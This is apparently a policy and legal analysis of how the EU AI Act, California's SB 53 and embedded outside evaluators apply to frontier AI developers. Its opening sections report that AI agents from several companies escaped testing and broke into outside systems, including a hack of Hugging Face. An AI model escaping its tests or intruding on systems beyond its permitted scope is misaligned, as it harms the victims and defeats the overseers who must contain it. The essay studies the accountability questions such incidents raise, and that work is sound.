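Under Article 2(8), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before its maker places it on the market. This exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Its scope became an urgent question in the summer of 2026, when several companies' agents escaped from tests and broke into outside systems.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack on 21 July. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. European Commission officials said both companies had told them about the incidents before disclosing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, has also mentioned incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent testing organisations.

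In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings as early as December, although the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

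On the reading that favours the companies, the Act does not cover a model in testing until its maker supplies it to someone, even if the test goes badly wrong. The exception for real-world testing may not change this. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to collect data, and an accidental escape does not easily fit that definition.

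A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* read the Act differently. The official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face. This is sensible policy, since a hack does the same harm to its victims whether or not the model has been released. But this reading is hard to find in the Act's text, because a company does not supply a model to the market by losing control of it.

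Bloomberg's sources suggest a stronger argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may come from the model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would add little if everything before release were exempt. The companies can answer that the duty applies only to models they have put on the market, which would exclude a separate experimental model.

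OpenAI was testing two models, one of which it had not released, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. If the other was already on sale in Europe, testing it was not pre-release research. The Hugging Face hack took place in July, when the duties for general-purpose models applied but the Commission could not yet fine companies for breaking them, so OpenAI could argue that a fine would be retroactive.

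Under the companies' reading, a developer could keep its most capable model in-house, test it dangerously for years and never come under the Act. But a company cannot tell under the official's reading whether the Act covers a test until the test has gone wrong. A clearer rule would apply from a step the company controls, such as the first time it tests a powerful model's ability to hack.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive also applies only to products that a company has put on the market or into service, so it does not fill this gap.

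### Holding a company to its own promises

SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with its own safety framework, but does not specify how safe a model must be. Breaking the framework is a violation, so a court has something definite to compare with the company's conduct. If a company commits in its framework to an outside review before any release, then releases a model without one, the state can prove a violation without proving that the model was dangerous or that managers knew it was.

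A framework can also help an injured person's case. American courts commonly treat a company's internal safety policy as evidence, but not conclusive evidence, of what reasonable care required. If managers broke a rule they had written to control a particular danger, they can hardly claim that the danger never occurred to them.

Holding developers to their own safety frameworks, as SB 53 does, can reward vague promises. Suppose one developer promises to test every model for 500 hours and stops at 450, while another promises "appropriate testing" and does 20. The first has broken the law and the second probably hasn't. SB 53 lists topics that a framework must cover, but mostly leaves the developer to decide what to say about them. The developer can also change the framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with a reason, so it could weaken a commitment, release a model the next week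 and publish the change after that.

Anthropic recently pledged to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make future models more capable, but exempted safety work. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which research counts as safety work, and that outsiders cannot check its claim that it delayed its next training run. The 14-day wait is easy to enforce if someone can see the records, but a dispute would arise over what the exemption covers.

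Even loosely worded commitments can have some force once they are public. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in November that the company seemed to have crossed it already. Anthropic said in a securities filing that month that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

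Regulators can make vagueness less useful to companies by specifying what their safety documents must contain. Europe's code of practice expects companies to define measurable levels of risk and explain why a model's risk is acceptable, and New York's regulator could use its rule-making power to require similar details. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. This ban is much easier to apply to specific claims than to general expressions of concern for safety.

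### Evaluators inside the company

A promise is easier to enforce if an independent party can check whether the company kept it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In October, Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each working within an agreed scope.

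An embedded evaluator can record what the company's data shows before anyone is hurt, so hindsight cannot distort the record. If METR warns Anthropic in writing on 1 March that a monitoring system fails, the company has notice from that day. A court would also find the warning harder to dismiss than one from an employee with a grievance. To prove that the system failed, plaintiffs would usually need the evaluator's testimony or the underlying data, because an outsider's report is not the company's own statement and may be hearsay.

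The companies keep some control over what the public learns. OpenAI's assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Yet the redactions were extensive in METR's study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which ran from 12 August to 29 October. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that it could help other developers (METR's summary is reproduced in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

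METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions that mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public must rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal. In METR's earlier *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic requested no specific redactions, but the company report under review also relied heavily on evidence that was not public.

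Redactions matter less in a lawsuit than in public debate. A court can order the company or the evaluator to produce the full report while keeping trade secrets confidential, and a confidentiality agreement between them does not normally prevent this. The scope of the evaluator's work is a more serious limit. If OpenAI's agreements left out a particular model or team, its assessors would have no records of it to produce.

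These arrangements are also voluntary. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require the developer to give any of them access. An evaluator that needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it, even if the contract promises independence. The House draft's mandatory audits would reduce that incentive if companies could not easily replace a critical auditor with a friendlier one.
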